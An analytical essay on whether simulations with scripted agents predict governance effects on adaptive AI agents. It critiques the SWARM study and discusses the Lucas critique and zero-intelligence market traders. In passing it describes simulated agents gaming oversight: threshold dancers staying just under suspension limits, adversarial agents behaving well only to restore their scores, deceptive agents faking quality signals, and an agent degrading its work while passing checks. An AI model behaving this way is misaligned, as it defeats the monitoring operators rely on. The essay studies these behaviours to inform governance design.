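# Can simulations with scripted agents predict how governance rules will affect adaptive AI agents?

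## Simulated agents, governance rules and what it means to predict an outcome

A multi-agent simulation is a computer program in which software agents interact, step by step, in an environment defined by a researcher. The agents may trade, draw on a common resource or hire one another for small jobs. At each step, an agent receives some information, chooses an action and gets a payoff, a number that represents what the action earned or cost it. Social scientists have long used such models to study how individual decisions produce patterns across a population. Researchers now also build them for populations of AI agents, often to test governance interventions, which are rules that someone outside the population imposes on it, such as a tax on transactions, a random audit, a suspension or a ban.

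To test a rule, the researcher runs the simulation with and without it, keeping everything else unchanged, and compares an outcome such as the share of interactions that did harm. Each run involves chance because the program randomly selects, for example, which agents meet or which transactions an auditor opens. A starting number, called the random seed, determines these draws, so changing the seed changes them. A single pair of runs may differ by luck, so the researcher repeats both conditions under several seeds and compares the averages, along with some measure of the spread. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, used five seeds for every setting of SWARM, their simulation of agents under taxes, audits and suspensions. Language models add further variation because the same prompt can yield different answers. Hyland-Wood,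 Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, saw such large differences between runs of a simulated town under identical rules that they call for several runs per condition in such studies.

### Scripted and adaptive agents

A scripted agent is a simulated agent that follows a decision rule its programmer wrote in advance, and that rule does not change during or between runs. Most older agent-based models use scripted agents. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), in a survey of the field, describes older models as representing decisions through explicit rules or probabilistic heuristics, whereas in newer ones a language model that interprets context and keeps a memory makes the decisions.

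An agent with a fixed rule can still respond to events. Tit for tat, the best-known script in the study of cooperation, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. An observer who saw only its moves might think it was learning, but its programmer chose in advance how it would respond to every history of play. If the payoffs changed so that cooperation was no longer worthwhile, it would still copy its partner's last move. SWARM's population includes an agent type of this kind, the "cautious reciprocator".

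An advantage of scripted agents is that the researcher knows why they acted as they did. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes an experiment that ran scripted agents and language models in the same simulated environment. The scripted agents followed explicit numerical preferences for producing and for attacking. All of them shared the same preferences within any one run, so a difference between two runs could come only from the difference in the rule. They provided a baseline for interpreting the language models' behaviour, which was harder to explain. The drawback is that the patterns in a scripted simulation largely follow from its author's design choices. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about pre-programmed trading algorithms, observing that any patterns that emerge among them follow from the design choices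 of the firms that wrote them.

An adaptive agent is one whose decision rule changes with experience. Three kinds matter here, and an invented example helps distinguish them. Suppose that agents do jobs for one another, earning 3 points for a careful job and 5 for one with a shortcut. An operator then starts auditing one job in four at random and fines the agent 12 points for any shortcut found. The fine averages 3 points per shortcut job, so a job with a shortcut now earns 2 points on average, less than a careful one.

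A scripted agent programmed to use the shortcut on every job keeps using it after the audit is introduced, and its earnings fall from 5 points a job to 2. The simulation will therefore show that the audit lowered the agents' earnings without improving the quality of their work. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge a similar limitation in their own largely rule-based agents, which treat taxes, freezes and audits as "mere accounting penalties".

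The simplest adaptive agent switches between the strategies on a strategy menu, the set that the simulation allows. Here the menu is "careful" and "shortcut". The agent tries both from time to time, compares their average earnings, and adopts the better one. Before the audit, it settles on shortcuts. Some time after the audit begins, it switches to careful work and the shortcuts disappear.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning (an RL agent) has no such list of named strategies. It learns by trial and error, gradually becoming more likely to take actions that have led to higher numerical reward in the circumstances it observes. Faced with this audit, it too would probably drift towards careful work. But if the auditor opened only large jobs and the agent could observe job size, it might learn to be careful on large jobs and cut corners on the rest, even though nobody had written down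 that strategy.

In an LLM agent, a large language model chooses the actions, using a prompt, a memory and a set of tools. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a loop in which the model plans a next step, acts through its tools, observes the result and begins again. The memory can be elaborate, as in Generative Agents, an early simulated town whose design *The Energy Society* (2026) summarises. Each agent there stored its experiences as text, retrieved the relevant ones, drew more general reflections from them and planned on that basis. The memory can also be a simple record, as in the ten-round games of *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), where both players see all past actions and payoffs before each move. The underlying model can stay the same throughout a run while the text on which it bases its next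 action changes. An LLM agent that is told of the audit and shown a list of its own fines might become careful, split its jobs into smaller ones, write to the auditor to dispute a fine, or carry on as before.

An LLM agent can do anything that its tools permit and still fail to choose the action with the highest payoff. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had language models repeatedly play simple two-action games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. Although the prompt listed every payoff and the full history of play, the models often missed the best action and showed a persistent preference for one action letter over the other. The researchers also extracted estimates of hidden facts, such as the opponent's strategy, from the models' internal activity. Across the games they studied, playing optimally on those estimates would have raised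 payoffs in about 95% of cases, so the models had often registered useful information without acting on it. The main tests used open models of 20 to 70 billion parameters, well short of the strongest now available, and the prompt for these two-action games asked for a single letter with no explanation. The result therefore shows that language models can fail to respond to payoffs, but not how common this would be in a stronger model with room to reason. It is still enough to show that we can't assume an agent will respond to a fine just because it is a language model. In the town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues simulated, sanctions did not change the behaviour of the sanctioned LLM agents.

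### Internal validity, external validity and the invariance assumption

Any experiment, simulated or not, can be judged on its internal and external validity. Internal validity is whether the comparison within the study is sound, which here means that the rule, and nothing else, produced the difference between the two conditions. External validity is the extent to which a result found in one setting holds in another, which here means whether a result from simulated agents holds for deployed ones. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, take both terms from a classic text on research design by Shadish, Cook and Campbell, who describe external validity as whether a causal relationship "holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments, and outcomes".

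Simulations do very well on internal validity. Athey and Imbens warn that even a randomised experiment can go wrong when participants affect one another, since the treated may influence the untreated. A researcher can avoid this in a simulation by applying the rule to a whole population and comparing whole runs. Ordinary mistakes are still possible, such as a fault in the code, too few seeds, or a "strict" condition that also contains a different mix of agents. These precautions do not address external validity, which Athey and Imbens stress that no study design can guarantee. They trace most concerns about it to effects that differ between populations, and they recommend repeating a study in several settings that differ in known ways. They cite one reassuring example, an analysis of seven randomised microfinance trials that found remarkably consistent results.

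For scripted agents the worry takes a particular form. Write Y(g, s) for the average outcome when the governance rule is g and the agents behave by decision rule s. Let g₀ and g₁ be the situations without and with the intervention, and let s₀ and s₁ be the ways in which deployed agents behave in each. The true effect of the intervention then splits into two parts:

Y(g₁, s₁) − Y(g₀, s₀) = [Y(g₁, s₀) − Y(g₀, s₀)] + [Y(g₁, s₁) − Y(g₁, s₀)]

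The first bracket is the mechanical effect of the rule when agents behave as before, and the second is the effect of their change in behaviour. A simulation with scripted agents can measure the first, provided that the script resembles s₀, but it cannot measure the second. Taking its result as the whole effect therefore requires the invariance assumption, which is that agents follow the same decision rule before and after the intervention (s₁ = s₀).

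In the audit example, let Y be the share of jobs with a shortcut. For agents who switch within the menu, that share falls from 100% to 0%. The first bracket is zero, because agents who carry on as before take as many shortcuts as ever, so the entire effect is in the second bracket. The script perfectly matched the adaptive agents' behaviour before the audit, but this did not help predict the audit's effect. A close fit to how agents behave today is evidence about s₀ only. This problem is well known in econometrics. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) holds that policy evaluation needs quantities that stay the same when the policy changes, a criterion the economist Robert Lucas set out in 1976. It also holds that data from a single policy regime cannot show that a quantity meets this criterion.

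The invariance assumption differs from external validity. If a script misdescribes deployed agents from the start, the result may not carry over even if no agent changes its behaviour. Behaviour may also change for reasons unrelated to the rule. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) lists crises and technological breakthroughs among the causes that disrupt economic relationships, alongside the policy's own effect on how people decide to work, save or invest. Replacing a model with its successor could similarly change how AI agents behave. The assumption can also be false without much harm to the prediction, if the agents change in ways that hardly affect the outcome of interest.

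### Four things a simulation may be asked to predict

How much harm a false invariance assumption does depends on what the simulation is supposed to predict. Any model "predicts" in the weak sense of computing an output from its settings. Someone about to introduce a rule needs prediction in a stronger sense, which is correctly anticipating something not yet observed. Prediction in this stronger sense can have four targets.

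The hardest thing to predict is the size of an effect, for example that an audit will cut harmful interactions by a fifth. The simulation has to get both the rule's mechanical effect and the agents' response right, or the errors in the two have to cancel by luck. Predicting only the direction of an effect is easier. A rule that suspends offenders reduces harm mechanically by removing those who cause it. Harm will also fall in deployment unless the agents' response outweighs this reduction, for example because offenders return under new names and behave worse than before.

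Simulations with scripted agents can rank rules wrongly, even though an error that affects all the rules equally drops out of the comparison. Rules differ in how much they change agents' incentives, and scripted agents don't respond to those changes, so the error varies from rule to rule. Suppose the operator in the example could charge a flat fee of 1 point a job instead of auditing. With the scripted agents, shortcuts stay at 100% under either rule, while earnings fall to 4 points under the fee and to 2 under the audit, so the fee looks better. With agents who switch, the audit ends shortcuts, but the fee doesn't change their behavior because it applies equally to careful and careless work. An operator who cared about the quality of the work would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the scripted simulation, even though the comparison was sound.

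The fourth target is whether a failure is possible. A simulation may show that some combination of rule and behaviour can halt trade, or let a careful offender stay just under the threshold for suspension. One run is enough to show this, and the behaviour need not be typical, as long as deployed agents would be capable of it. But the absence of failures among scripted agents does not show that failure is impossible, because nobody may have written a script that produces one.

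These lesser targets are legitimate. *Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) gives sixteen reasons other than prediction for building a model, including bracketing outcomes within plausible ranges and demonstrating trade-offs. Epstein adds that people who reject explicit models still rely on models in their heads, whose assumptions nobody can inspect. An operator who ignores every simulation of an audit will still guess how agents would respond to it.

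### Why the question is a practical one in 2026

The report by Reid and colleagues, which the Australian government commissioned and published in August 2026, suggests who might need an answer to this question. It says that organisations still rarely connect agents to one another by design, but that agents already act across company boundaries. Automated negotiators bargain with Walmart's suppliers, who for now are human, and retailers' pricing systems respond to competitors' prices many times a day. For shared environments of this kind, the report describes controls such as quotas, reputation mechanisms and automatic circuit breakers, whose settings somebody has to choose. It recommends testing in simulated or sandboxed environments, but warns that existing evaluations rely on simplified simulations. This leaves a "wide validity gap" between what is tested and what happens in use, where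 agents adapt to their surroundings and to each other. A firm that cannot bring its counterparties into a joint test may build stand-ins for them, but the result then depends heavily on the firm's assumptions about how those agents work. The report also advises hiding the trigger conditions of circuit breakers from participants so that their agents do not game them, whereas a scripted agent would have no use for that information.

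Researchers have taken four broad positions on this problem. Some hold that the rules of an environment shape outcomes more than its agents do, so much of what scripted simulations find will carry over to adaptive agents. Others, following Lucas, argue that a new rule changes the behaviour on which it was tested, so scripted results are a poor guide to policy. A third group would keep the simulation but have it generate the agents' strategies, either through learning or by calculating which strategies would benefit them under each rule. A fourth group thinks simulations should contain LLM agents because those are what organisations deploy. Lee and colleagues go further and want societies of such agents studied as a subject in their own right.

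## What one simulation with scripted agents found

The SWARM study, which Aiersilan and Savitt published in April 2026, is small enough to check by hand. Five to ten scripted agents interact over 20 epochs, or rounds, of 15 steps each. At each step, one agent (the initiator) proposes an interaction to another (the counterparty), which accepts or rejects it. Aiersilan and Savitt ran seven scenarios with different mixes of agents and rules, then varied the strength of five of the rules, one at a time. Their main finding is that strict governance reduced the population's welfare by over 40% without making it safer.

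### The agents and how SWARM scores them

Each agent type is a set of rules for producing observable signals. Honest agents make good progress on their tasks, averaging 0.8 on a scale from −1 to +1, and rarely redo work. Opportunistic agents seek immediate gain and ignore harm to others. Their progress averages 0.4, with wide variation, and they typically redo a job about once. Deceptive agents make almost no progress but make the interaction look good, and adversarial agents deliberately set tasks back. Cautious agents deal only with partners with spotless records, and the cautious reciprocator also plays tit for tat.

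Two further types respond to the rules. The "adaptive adversarial" agent behaves well briefly after a suspension to repair its score, then resumes doing harm. The "threshold dancer" reads the suspension threshold and keeps its score just good enough to avoid suspension. Despite their names, both are scripted agents, because their programmers wrote the evasion in advance.

SWARM then scores each interaction. In truth an interaction is either beneficial or harmful, but nobody in a real deployment could observe this directly, so Aiersilan and Savitt estimate it from four signals:

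v̂ = 0.4 × task progress + 0.2 × rework score + 0.2 × verifier score + 0.2 × change in engagement

The rework score is 1 if nothing had to be redone, −0.4 after one repeat and −0.82 after two. The verifier score works similarly, falling with each rejection by a checker and each flag for misuse of a tool. Engagement is how much more or less involved the counterparty becomes. A standard S-shaped function turns the total into a proxy label p, the estimated probability that the interaction was beneficial:

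p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v̂))

For an honest agent with progress of 0.8, no rework, no flags and no change in engagement, v̂ is 0.72 and p is about 0.81. Toxicity is the average of 1 − p over all accepted interactions, so this agent's interaction would count as 0.19 in that average.

The label also determines the money. Let s⁺ be the gain from a beneficial interaction, s⁻ the loss from a harmful one, and h the harm that a harmful one does to outsiders. The expected surplus S and the expected harm E are

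S = p·s⁺ − (1 − p)·s⁻

E = (1 − p)·h

and the two agents receive

initiator: θS − τ − c_a − ρ_a·E + w·r_a

counterparty: (1 − θ)S + τ − c_b − ρ_b·E + w·r_b

Here θ is the initiator's share of the surplus, τ is any payment from the initiator to the counterparty, and c is what taxes, audits and similar rules cost each agent. The harm charge ρ is the fraction of the expected harm that an agent must pay for. The last term is a reward for reputation r, weighted by w. Welfare is the sum of all these payoffs over a run.

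In the Baseline scenario, s⁺ is 2, s⁻ is 1, h is 2 and θ is 0.5. The honest interaction above therefore has a surplus of about 1.43, or 0.71 for each side, and an expected harm of 0.38. With no harm charge, that harm doesn't reduce either side's payoff, and welfare excludes it.

Because p enters every formula, SWARM treats an agent that looks good as if it were good. A deceptive agent with no task progress, no rework, no flags and full engagement has a v̂ of 0.6 and a p of 0.77. In a check on the weights, Aiersilan and Savitt report an average p of 0.742 for honest agents, so a deceptive agent that fakes every other signal perfectly can outscore a typical honest one. SWARM would then count its worthless work as surplus. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that nobody has yet calibrated the label against outcomes judged by people.

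The function also limits the range of toxicity. Since v̂ lies between −1 and +1, p lies between 0.12 and 0.88, so even a population of flawless agents would have a toxicity of 0.12. The same check on the weights gives adversarial agents an average p of 0.098, which is below the published formula's minimum, so some setting in that check must have differed from those in the paper. The main results don't depend on the check, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat exact values with some care.

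### Why a harm charge changed welfare and nothing else

When no agent changes its behaviour, some of SWARM's rules only reduce what agents earn from interactions, while others prevent interactions from taking place. A transaction tax, a fine after a random audit and the harm charge only reduce earnings. The circuit breaker prevents interactions by freezing an agent for some epochs once its running toxicity passes a threshold or it has accumulated too many violations. A requirement to deposit a stake can do both, since an agent loses part of its deposit for violations and cannot take part without enough money.

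The harm charge is the clearest example of a rule that only imposes a charge. Aiersilan and Savitt raised it from 0, where agents face no charge for the harm they do, to 1. The last column of the table gives the values on a straight line through the top and bottom rows.

| Harm charge ρ | Toxicity | Welfare | 262.14 − 329.65ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.3150 | 262.14 | 262.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.3150 | 229.18 | 229.18 |
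| 0.3 | 0.3150 | 163.24 | 163.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.3150 | 97.32 | 97.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.3150 | 31.38 | 31.39 |
| 1.0 | 0.3150 | −67.51 | −67.51 |

The line reproduces the four middle rows to within 0.01, as the formulas require. No script depends on ρ, so with the same five seeds, the same agents propose the same interactions, with the same labels, at every setting. The spread of toxicity across seeds is also identical in all six rows. Welfare is therefore a fixed sum of other payoffs minus ρ times a fixed sum of expected harm, which is linear in ρ. Anyone with the results for two settings could have calculated the other four without running the program.

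In the earlier decomposition, the mechanical effect of a harm charge on toxicity is exactly zero. Any effect in deployment must come from agents changing what they do, which the scripted agents in the sweep cannot do. Aiersilan and Savitt note that the charge adds a cost without changing the quality of the interactions, and they attribute the collapse in welfare to the lack of adaptive responses in their scripts. The figure of 0.315 is therefore no evidence that such charges fail to make agents safer.

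Under the study's formulas, each side pays ρ times the whole expected harm. If both sides face the same rate, as they do in the one scenario whose rates the study spells out, together they pay for the harm once at ρ = 0.5, where welfare is still 97, and twice at ρ = 1, where welfare is negative. This reading fits the project's home page, SWARM's *System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent Systems*, which uses the term "full externality pricing" for any rate of 0.5 or more. Aiersilan and Savitt conclude from the last row of the table that making agents bear all the harm leaves the population unsustainable, but on this reading the agents in that row pay for double the harm.

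SWARM subtracts the charge from the agents' payoffs and credits it to nobody. If both sides pay the same rate, the total harm in this sweep is about 165. The combined total for the agents, the outsiders who suffer the harm, and whoever collects the charge is then about 97 at every value of ρ. The fall from 262 to −67 therefore reflects a change in who pays, while what the population produces stays the same. Counting only the agents' payoffs also produced an odd result on SWARM's home page, where populations with only 20% honest agents had 55% higher welfare than entirely honest ones. The project describes this as a measurement artefact that disappears once ρ reaches 0.5.

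### What happened under the other rules

The remaining four sweeps appear to use the same population as the Strict Governance scenario. Three of them include the setting used in that scenario, and at that setting each has exactly the same toxicity (0.2996) and welfare (108.50) as the scenario. The table lists the loosest and tightest settings of each rule, plus the intermediate settings for the circuit breaker.

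| Rule and setting | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax, 0% | 0.2936 | 136.15 |
| Transaction tax, 30% | 0.3131 | 72.40 |
| Audit probability, 0 | 0.2985 | 111.89 |
| Audit probability, 0.5 | 0.2998 | 106.74 |
| Reputation kept in full each epoch | 0.2922 | 117.72 |
| 70% of reputation kept each epoch | 0.3032 | 108.16 |
| Circuit breaker threshold, 0.80 | 0.3265 | 146.99 |
| Circuit breaker threshold, 0.65 | 0.3265 | 146.99 |
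| Circuit breaker threshold, 0.50 | 0.3327 | 143.88 |
| Circuit breaker threshold, 0.35 | 0.2996 | 108.50 |
| Circuit breaker threshold, 0.20 | 0.3347 | 38.21 |

The circuit breaker stands out because tightening its threshold from 0.65 to 0.35 lowered toxicity by 0.027, two to three times the standard deviation across seeds. It also reduced welfare by about a quarter. No agent had to learn anything, because toxicity is averaged over the interactions that go ahead, and freezing an agent removes its interactions from the average. For example, if six interactions have a toxicity of 0.25 and two have 0.60, the average is about 0.34. Freezing the agent behind the two more toxic interactions lowers the average to 0.25, while a charge of any size leaves it at 0.34.

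Exclusion can also remove the wrong agents. With the threshold at 0.20, toxicity was higher than with no tightening, and welfare fell by three quarters. Aiersilan and Savitt describe this setting as overly aggressive. By their figures, an honest agent with the average p of 0.742 has a toxicity of about 0.26. That is below a threshold of 0.35 but above one of 0.20, so the tightest setting probably froze honest agents too.

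In the Adversarial Red Team scenario, where half of the eight agents are adversarial, exclusion went further. After an early phase of exploitation, the rules locked out agents until all interactions stopped for the remaining epochs. SWARM AI Safety's *SWARM Safety*, the documentation published with the project's software, reports a similar breakdown across 11 scenarios. Populations with up to 37.5% adversarial agents survived, while those with 50% had stopped producing any welfare by epoch 12 to 14. These results depend less on the invariance assumption than the sweeps do, at least as demonstrations that a shutdown is possible, because a deployed agent could behave like the adversarial script.

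The tax's effect is less straightforward than the harm charge's. Toxicity rose slightly under the tax, from 0.294 to 0.313. Labels don't depend on payoffs, so collecting the tax could not by itself have changed toxicity, and the tax must have altered which interactions went ahead. Aiersilan and Savitt say that it reduced activity, but they don't trace which agents traded less. A scripted agent can have a payoff condition in its script, and a charge will then rule out some interactions that would otherwise have just met that condition.

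Auditing half of all interactions instead of none changed toxicity by about 0.001. The agents' scripts record penalties but don't change behavior in response, so no penalty could deter them, and the near-zero result followed from how they were written. This makes it harder to accept the paper's suggestion that the deterrent effect may already be saturated at low audit rates, or that the penalty should be stronger "to induce behavioral change".

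Reputation is a similar case. Toxicity was lowest and welfare highest when reputation did not decay. The paper proposes that decay demotivates agents that rely on accumulated trust, but these scripted agents have no motivation to lose. Reputation is a term in the payoff formulas, so letting it decay directly reduces measured welfare. The change in toxicity, 0.011, is not much larger than the variation between seeds at the fastest rate of decay.

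### The 40% loss of welfare

The headline result is that welfare was 40.2% lower under Strict Governance (108.50) than under Baseline (181.38), which had no rules. Strict Governance had a 10% tax, a circuit breaker set at 0.35, audits of one interaction in four and a reputation that decayed by 15% an epoch. Aiersilan and Savitt call the difference in welfare the cost of governance. Toxicity rounded to 0.300 in both scenarios.

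Baseline and Strict Governance differ in their agents and payoffs as well as their rules. Baseline has five agents: three honest, one opportunistic and one deceptive. Strict Governance has those five plus a second opportunist and an adversarial agent. In Strict Governance, a beneficial interaction yields 2.5 rather than 2.0, a harmful one loses 1.5 rather than 1.0, the harm to outsiders is 3.0 rather than 2.0, and reputation counts for 50% more. The difference in population is the internal validity problem mentioned in the first section. The five seeds can't separate the effect of the rules from the effects of these other differences, because they measure only chance variation within each scenario.

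It is also unclear whether the 40% figure is too high or too low. Two more agents and larger gains should raise total welfare, which would mean the rules actually reduce welfare by more than 40%. But an adversarial agent and larger losses should lower total welfare, which would make the true reduction smaller. Finding out would require a run of the Strict Governance population with its own payoffs and every rule switched off, which the study doesn't include.

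The sweeps partly answer this, because they vary one rule while holding that population and its payoffs fixed. With the other strict rules in place, toxicity is 0.3265 when the circuit breaker is set at 0.65 and 0.2996 when it is set at 0.35. So at least one of the strict rules made this population safer by SWARM's own measure. The tax made outcomes slightly worse, since removing it would have lowered toxicity to 0.2936 and raised welfare to 136.15. Toxicity could be equal in the two scenarios because the strict rules brought a worse population down to Baseline's level, rather than because they had no effect.

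Another comparison by the project supports the same conclusion. SWARM AI Safety describes 42 runs of seven mixes of agents, each with and without governance. Governance lowered toxicity at every share of adversarial agents, by 0.071 on average. With no adversarial agents present, it lowered toxicity by 0.066 and welfare by 57.6%. This like-for-like comparison supports the claim that governance reduces welfare, but contradicts the claim that it brings no safety.

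The Threshold Dancer scenario raises a smaller doubt of the same kind. Its agents achieved the highest welfare of all, 354.80, with a high toxicity of 0.353, and Aiersilan and Savitt take this as evidence that binary thresholds invite exploitation. They describe the dancers as staying just below a freezing threshold of about 0.35, but their configuration sets that scenario's threshold at 0.80, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from evasion. The general worry is still reasonable, and SWARM AI Safety warns users of the software that a more capable agent may easily evade a circuit breaker that catches a less capable one.

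### Whether the findings transfer to LLM agents

Aiersilan and Savitt write that governance mechanisms designed for scripted agents "transfer without modification to LLM-backed agents". This could mean that the same software can score and tax a language model's actions. It could also mean that a rule has the same effect on a population of LLM agents as on a scripted one, which is what an operator would want to know. Testing the second claim requires running both kinds of agents with and without the rule, then comparing the rule's effect on each.

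None of the companion experiments with language models has that design. One used Concordia, a Google DeepMind framework for simulating characters driven by a language model, with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The characters made 305 proposals, eight times as many as the scripted agents. Their average p was about 0.75, and their payoffs were 0.544, against 0.551 for the scripted agents. The similar payoffs are mildly reassuring, but the experiment compared the two kinds of agent under only one set of rules, so it doesn't show how either would respond to a change in the rules. The difference in activity is also a reason for caution, because the total burden of any tax on interactions depends on how many there are.

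Aiersilan and Savitt ran 54 episodes with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructing some agents to behave badly, to see whether behaviour got worse. None of 19 statistical comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and they infer that the models' safety training is robust. So few episodes could easily have missed a real but moderate effect, and they admit that limited budgets weakened the statistics. The experiment did not test the effect of governance rules.

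In this experiment, agents explicitly instructed to be safe scored slightly higher on toxicity, because the program that scores their text rated cautious, watchful language as less cooperative. A circuit breaker that relied on these scores would penalize the most careful agents most. A simulation with scripted agents could not have shown this problem, because those agents produce the signals directly, with no text to misjudge. This finding is probably the most useful evidence on external validity in the companion experiments, and it is evidence against results carrying over smoothly from scripted agents to adaptive ones.

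In a market with deceptive traders, GPT-4o Mini turned down about 73 of 80 possible trades. Aiersilan and Savitt interpret this as the rational caution economists expect when buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad, but it might equally be a general reluctance to trade. They report no run of the same model in an honest market, which would distinguish the two explanations. Again, they also report no comparison of runs with and without a rule. All of these models date from 2024, so even a well-designed test on them would not show how current models respond.

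Two companion experiments did not involve language models in this way. In one, a simulated agent kept lowering the quality of its work over 579 interactions until it had cut its costs by 98%. It passed pass-or-fail checks throughout, but averages and trends in p revealed the decline. This supports SWARM's case for using graded labels for detection, but the experiment did not test a governance rule. In the other, a 15% transaction tax reduced welfare from 165.1 to 140.0, while toxicity stayed between 0.31 and 0.34. This repeats the main finding but does not test it on a different kind of agent.

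The experiment that comes closest to comparing adaptive with fixed agents used Mesa, a general-purpose library for agent-based models, and no language model. Aiersilan and Savitt combined the harm charge with an acceptance threshold that adjusted over time. Compared with a fixed threshold, toxicity fell by 34%, and at ρ = 1 welfare rose by 137%, a difference of more than eleven standard deviations. When they added learning agents, which could improve their work after a rejection, the combination did better than the non-adaptive version at every level of the charge. Some of the gain presumably comes from the moving threshold, which rejects poor work as well as charging for harm. The agents also learned from rejection, which is a different signal from a charge on harm. Still, this is the only case in which the study tests adaptive and fixed behaviour under the same rule, and the result changed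 substantially.

That finding agrees with the limitation that Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge in their static agents, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim of transfer. They also concede that real deployments will contain unknown types of agent and that SWARM simplifies the decision about which interactions to accept. Yet in the same paper they offer the sweeps as "actionable calibration guidance" for setting the rules. SWARM AI Safety, the project's documentation, is more careful and tells users not to present simulation results as ground truth about real systems.

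The software already includes agents that learn by reinforcement and agents that learn from a memory of past interactions, so anyone could repeat the harm-charge sweep with them. Determining whether honest work would benefit these agents under SWARM's payoffs takes a separate calculation. But if they did respond to the charge, the response would be easy to detect, because toxicity would vary with ρ and welfare would generally no longer be linear in ρ.

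## The view that rules shape outcomes more than agents do

When SWARM's circuit breaker froze an agent, that agent's interactions stopped, whatever its script contained. Economists have found a much stronger effect of this kind in some markets, where traders who pick prices at random do about as well, as a group, as people trying to make money. If this were true in general, a simulation could get its agents badly wrong and still predict the outcome, as long as it got the rules right.

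### Traders who bid at random

The result comes from Gode and Sunder (1993), who replaced the people in a market experiment with "zero-intelligence" programs. The market was a double auction, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asks, and a trade takes place when a bid reaches an ask. Each buyer has a private value for a unit of the good, and each seller has a private cost. The total gain from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price determines only how they split it. Allocative efficiency is the total gain from all trades divided by the largest possible total.

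Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, traces the result to a university course on program trading. Twelve students, six buying and six selling, first traded by keyboard. They then wrote programs to trade for them and asked Sunder to enter one too. Sunder and Gode's program had one line of trading strategy. A seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. The program had no memory and did not try to make a profit. Twelve copies of it, trading in the same market, produced prices that varied more than the students' but ended up close to the $82 to $86 that economic theory predicted. Efficiency was about 99%, almost the same as the students'. Gode and Sunder assumed they had made a programming error and spent months looking for it.

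Sunder lists three ways for a market to lose efficiency: traders make trades that lose money, they miss trades that would have gained, or the wrong traders get the goods. The ban on losses rules out the first, because any trade must satisfy

value ≥ bid ≥ ask ≥ cost

and so can't reduce the total. Persistence takes care of the second. Traders go on submitting new random prices, so given enough time they complete every profitable trade still open to them.

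The remaining problem is that the wrong traders may get the goods, which random bidding makes less likely but can't prevent. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, give the example of one seller with a cost of $7 and two buyers who value the unit at $19 and $13. Efficiency is 100% if the first buyer gets it and 50% if the second does. If the seller asks $10, a random bid between $0 and $19 reaches the asking price about 47% of the time, and one between $0 and $13 about 23% of the time. The first buyer is then about twice as likely to get the unit, if both are equally likely to bid next. If the asking price is above $13, only the first can buy. When two buyers' values are close, the wrong one wins more often, but efficiency falls only slightly.

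Prices settle for a related reason. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs tend to trade early, leaving traders who can agree only within a narrow range. The ban on losses also helps prices settle. When Gode and Sunder removed it, the random traders' prices looked nothing like the students', and restoring it removed much of the difference.

In the earlier decomposition, the outcome Y(g, s) hardly changed when a random number replaced a student's judgement as the decision rule s. Gode and Sunder (1997), in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient*, attribute this to the market's rules, which produce high efficiency as long as individuals stay within them. Sunder notes that even the ban on losses is almost indistinguishable from the budget and settlement constraints that markets impose anyway.

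Some evidence also comes from real markets. In *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005) tested a model in which orders arrive at random on London Stock Exchange data. They suggest that institutional constraints may sometimes dominate strategic behaviour.

### A price ceiling imposed on random traders

Random traders matched the students' efficiency under one set of rules, but this doesn't show that they can be used to predict the effect of changing the rules. Gode and Sunder's 2003 study comes closer because it tested a rule change, a price ceiling slightly above the equilibrium price (where supply equals demand). Standard theory predicts that such a ceiling has no effect, but experiments with people in the early 1980s had found that it does affect trading.

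The random traders ignored the ceiling, and the market rejected any bid or ask above it. With an equilibrium price of 46.5 and a ceiling of 47, the average price fell to 45.01. No trader had changed its behaviour. The average fell because the ceiling ruled out high trade prices but not low ones.

Five of the seven effects found in the experiments with people reappeared. Prices were skewed away from the ceiling, rose during each trading period and varied less towards the end of the period. Efficiency stayed near 100%, and some profit moved from sellers to buyers. The two missing effects were a brief overshoot in prices after the ceiling is lifted, which requires traders who remember the ceiling, and lasting differences in bargaining skill, which identical traders can't have.

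This is good evidence that a rule's mechanical effect can account for much of its total effect. It does not show that the people in the original experiments kept their behaviour fixed. The earlier experimenters had conjectured that a ceiling forces sellers to open lower and that buyers then lower their bids, and this may also have happened. Gode and Sunder treat random traders and fully strategic traders as two benchmarks, with human behaviour somewhere between them.

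### What survives the reply of Cliff and Bruten

In a 1997 reply, *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten showed that the average price among random traders can differ significantly from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are asymmetric. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every seller has a cost of $50 and there are more units for sale than buyers want. Competition between sellers should push the price down to $50. But random sellers ask anything from $50 to $200, so no trade takes place below $50 and almost all take place above it, which makes the average price too high.

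Efficiency in this example is still 100%, since every buyer who values a unit at more than $50 eventually gets one and it doesn't matter which seller provides it. So the rules fix the total gain but not how it is divided. Simulations with random traders are therefore not a reliable way to predict how a new market rule would affect the fees agents pay or which agents grow rich.

The efficiency result also has limits. Sunder calculates that expected efficiency can fall to about 80% in a simplified market with one ideal pair of traders and an unlimited number of less suitable ones. In the market that Gode and Sunder first used for the price ceiling, efficiency would have been 88% even if every unit that could trade had traded, so near-perfect efficiency was not a demanding test. They added a market in which this minimum was 56% to make losses easier to detect.

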